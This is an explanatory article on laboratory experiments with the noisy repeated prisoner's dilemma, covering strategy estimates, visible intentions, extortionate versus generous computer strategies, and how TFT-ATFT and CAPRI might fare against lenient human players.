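Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many people used each of 20 strategies, then simulated how much each strategy would earn against that mix of players. These are some of the results for a benefit of four times the cost and a mistake in one move out of eight:

| Strategy | Lenient? | Forgiving? | Estimated share of players | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
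| Tit-for-two-tats | Yes | Yes | 20% | 29.7 |
| Grim trigger that waits for three bad rounds in a row | Yes | No | 11% | 29.2 |
| TFT | No | Yes | 7% | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | Yes | Yes | 6% | 28.1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | No | Only after mutual defection | 0% | 25.4 |
| Grim trigger | No | No | 4% | 24.0 |
| Always defect | No | No | 23% | 21.0 |

Tit-for-two-tats earned the most of any strategy that people used, but only 2% more than TFT. Strategies that were either lenient or forgiving did nearly as well as possible, and grim trigger did worse because it is neither. But leniency was profitable only when the benefit of cooperation was large enough relative to its cost. When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, "always defect" earned the most, at 3.7 points per game, and tit-for-two-tats earned 1.5.

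An opponent can exploit tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round, but hardly anyone seems to have tried. Defecting once at the start and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned very slightly more than any strategy people used, but Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone did this. The popular strategies therefore did well partly because the other players didn't look for their weaknesses. With more practice or larger stakes, people might have found them.

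"Always defect" remained common although it earned the least of these strategies. Sixteen percent of participants defected in more than 85% of all rounds, so some may never have found out that cooperating earned more.

FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in an online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study. It succeeded in that it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

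### How can researchers tell which strategy someone is using?

An experiment records moves, not strategies. If two people cooperate in every round, nobody can tell from their moves whether they were playing TFT, grim trigger or "always cooperate". Mistakes help distinguish these strategies because they show how people respond to defection.

Fudenberg and colleagues used a statistical method developed by the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette:

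1. Choose a list of possible strategies.
2. Assume that each person uses one of them throughout the last four games but sometimes chooses a move that doesn't fit it.
3. Calculate how likely each person's moves would be under each strategy.
4. Find the shares of the strategies that make everyone's moves, taken together, as likely as possible.

When the benefit was four times the cost and the computer introduced errors in one of every eight moves, the best estimate was that people departed from their strategy in about 9% of choices, beyond those errors. At that rate, each departure from a strategy makes someone's choices about ten times less likely under that strategy. If the choices depart from tit-for-two-tats twice and from TFT four times, they are about 100 times as likely under tit-for-two-tats as under TFT.

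The estimates are rough. The 20% share for tit-for-two-tats has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 34%. The method can also miss strategies used by fewer than 5% of people. When Fudenberg and colleagues tested the method on simulated players, it recovered the right shares, but those players used only strategies on the list.

A strategy missing from the list gets counted as another strategy. For example, Generous TFT, which forgives at random, shows up as "tit-for-three-tats". When Fudenberg and colleagues allowed for random strategies, most of the leniency still seemed to come from people who remembered more than one round.

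Other evidence for longer memory doesn't depend on the list. When mistakes were possible, a partner's move two rounds earlier helped to predict what people did next, even after taking the latest round into account. In the version without mistakes, that earlier move didn't significantly improve the prediction. We can therefore be fairly confident that people looked back further when mistakes were possible, but much less confident about the exact rules they followed.

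### What if people can see intentions?

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested whether mistakes were so damaging because players couldn't see each other's intentions. They used the same kind of game with one mistake in eight moves, but showed each player both the partner's intended move and the move the computer carried out. The table gives the share of cooperative moves in the last four games.

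| | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Mistakes, intentions shown | 60% | 75% |
| No mistakes | 49% | 78% |

Showing people their partners' intended moves brought cooperation back to about the level of games without mistakes. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, people's next move matched the intended one 82% of the time. People also used simpler strategies. With hidden intentions, only 43% of the cooperative strategies relied on no more than the previous round, but with visible intentions this rose to 74% in the low-benefit game and 81% in the high-benefit game. This suggests that people had been using earlier rounds to work out what their partners meant.

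Some players did take the actual moves into account. In the low-benefit game, an estimated 15% of players held a partner's accidental defection against them, even though they could see it was accidental. In the high-benefit game, an estimated 19% overlooked an intended defection if an accident had turned it into cooperation.

This is good evidence that uncertainty about intentions is a large part of the problem, although the comparison isn't perfect. Rand and colleagues took the results for hidden intentions from the earlier experiment, which had ended at least two years before, so they didn't assign people at random to the two versions. In the low-benefit game, showing intentions also makes mutual cooperation possible in equilibrium, which changes what is rational.

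Outside a laboratory, people usually have to rely on what others say about their intentions. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players announce their intended moves, truthfully or not. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The announcements increased cooperation when cooperating was very profitable but reduced it when cooperating was less profitable, so they are not a reliable substitute for seeing intentions.

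### People against extortionate programs

Extortionate strategies get the larger share of any gains from cooperation, while generous ones never earn more than the opponent. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs using such strategies, without being told what they were facing. Each player earned €0.30 per round for mutual cooperation and €0.10 for mutual defection.

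The programs' averages below come from the experiment. The students' averages are calculated from the fixed relation that each program enforces between the two payoffs. For the two strong programs, the calculated averages agree with what the students earned.

| Program | Program earned per round | Student earned per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.192 | about €0.13 |
| Mildly extortionate | €0.208 | about €0.17 |
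| Mildly generous | €0.235 | about €0.26 |
| Strongly generous | €0.237 | about €0.28 |

The extortionate programs outscored every student they played, while the generous ones earned less than their opponents on average. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous programs and 34% with the extortionate ones.

Students who refused to cooperate lost money but made their opponents lose more. Against the strong extortioner, a student whose cooperation rate was 10 percentage points lower earned about €0.011 less per round, while the program earned €0.029 less. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski suggest that fairness was an important reason for refusing. A student could earn the most against either kind of program by always cooperating, but this led to an equal outcome with a generous program and the most unequal outcome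 with an extortioner.

#### Does it matter that the opponent is a program?

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students and the two strong programs. They varied the length of the game and whether students knew they were playing against a program. The table shows which program earned more.

| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
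|---|---|---|
| **Students not told** | Generous | Generous |
| **Students told** | No significant difference | Extortionate |

When students knew they faced a program and had 500 rounds to learn how it behaved, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program averaged 2.26. Mutual cooperation was worth 3 points per round. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, a score no generous program can reach.

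In the 60-round games, students who knew they were playing a program still cooperated more with the generous program. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew they were playing a program and also had enough rounds to learn how it responded. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine and need many rounds to work out how a program that randomises will respond. Hilbe and colleagues therefore oversimplify in their review when they say that concern for fairness disappeared once participants knew their opponent was a program.

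Extortion can also succeed between people if the situation favours it. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player could regularly replace a co-player, who then earned nothing for a while. Players with this power got others to cooperate while cooperating much less themselves. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) found that extortion persisted when the player who finished ahead received a bonus, which directly rewarded players for being rivals.

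### Watching the other player's score

Rivalry can also be a motive. Hilbe and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Pieter van den Berg, Lucas Molleman and Franz Weissing as an example of the harm rivalry can do. In the experiment, people became less cooperative when they focused on how much others earned.

But a player can use a rival strategy without caring about the other player's score. TFT-ATFT and CAPRI, for example, respond only to past moves. The experiment is therefore a reason to be careful about encouraging people to compare payoffs, not evidence against these strategies.

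### Would TFT-ATFT or CAPRI work with people?

None of the experiments described here had people play against TFT-ATFT or CAPRI, and neither strategy was among the 20 that Fudenberg and colleagues looked for. The games in their study would also have been a hard test for both strategies. Two CAPRI players need three rounds without another mistake to recover from a first one. If each player makes a mistake in one move out of eight, the chance of three such rounds is (7/8)⁶, or about 45%, so they would fail to recover this way more than half the time.

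People's leniency could cause another problem. CAPRI's rules assume the opponent will punish an accidental defection, but most people in the high-benefit games did not punish the first one. Suppose Alice defects by accident against Bob, who plays tit-for-two-tats, and neither makes another mistake.

| | Slip | Next | Next | Next | Next | After that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice (CAPRI)** | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
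| **Bob** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| | | | | | | |
| **Alice (TFT-ATFT)** | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Bob** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

If Alice plays CAPRI, she cooperates once to accept punishment, but Bob doesn't punish her, and she then starts defecting. Bob eventually retaliates, and they both keep defecting until one of them cooperates by accident. If she plays TFT-ATFT, she keeps defecting until he retaliates, and they are cooperating again four rounds after the slip. She stays 4 points ahead because he punished her only once for two unanswered defections. TFT-ATFT therefore looks better than CAPRI against lenient opponents, even though CAPRI recovers faster when both players use it.
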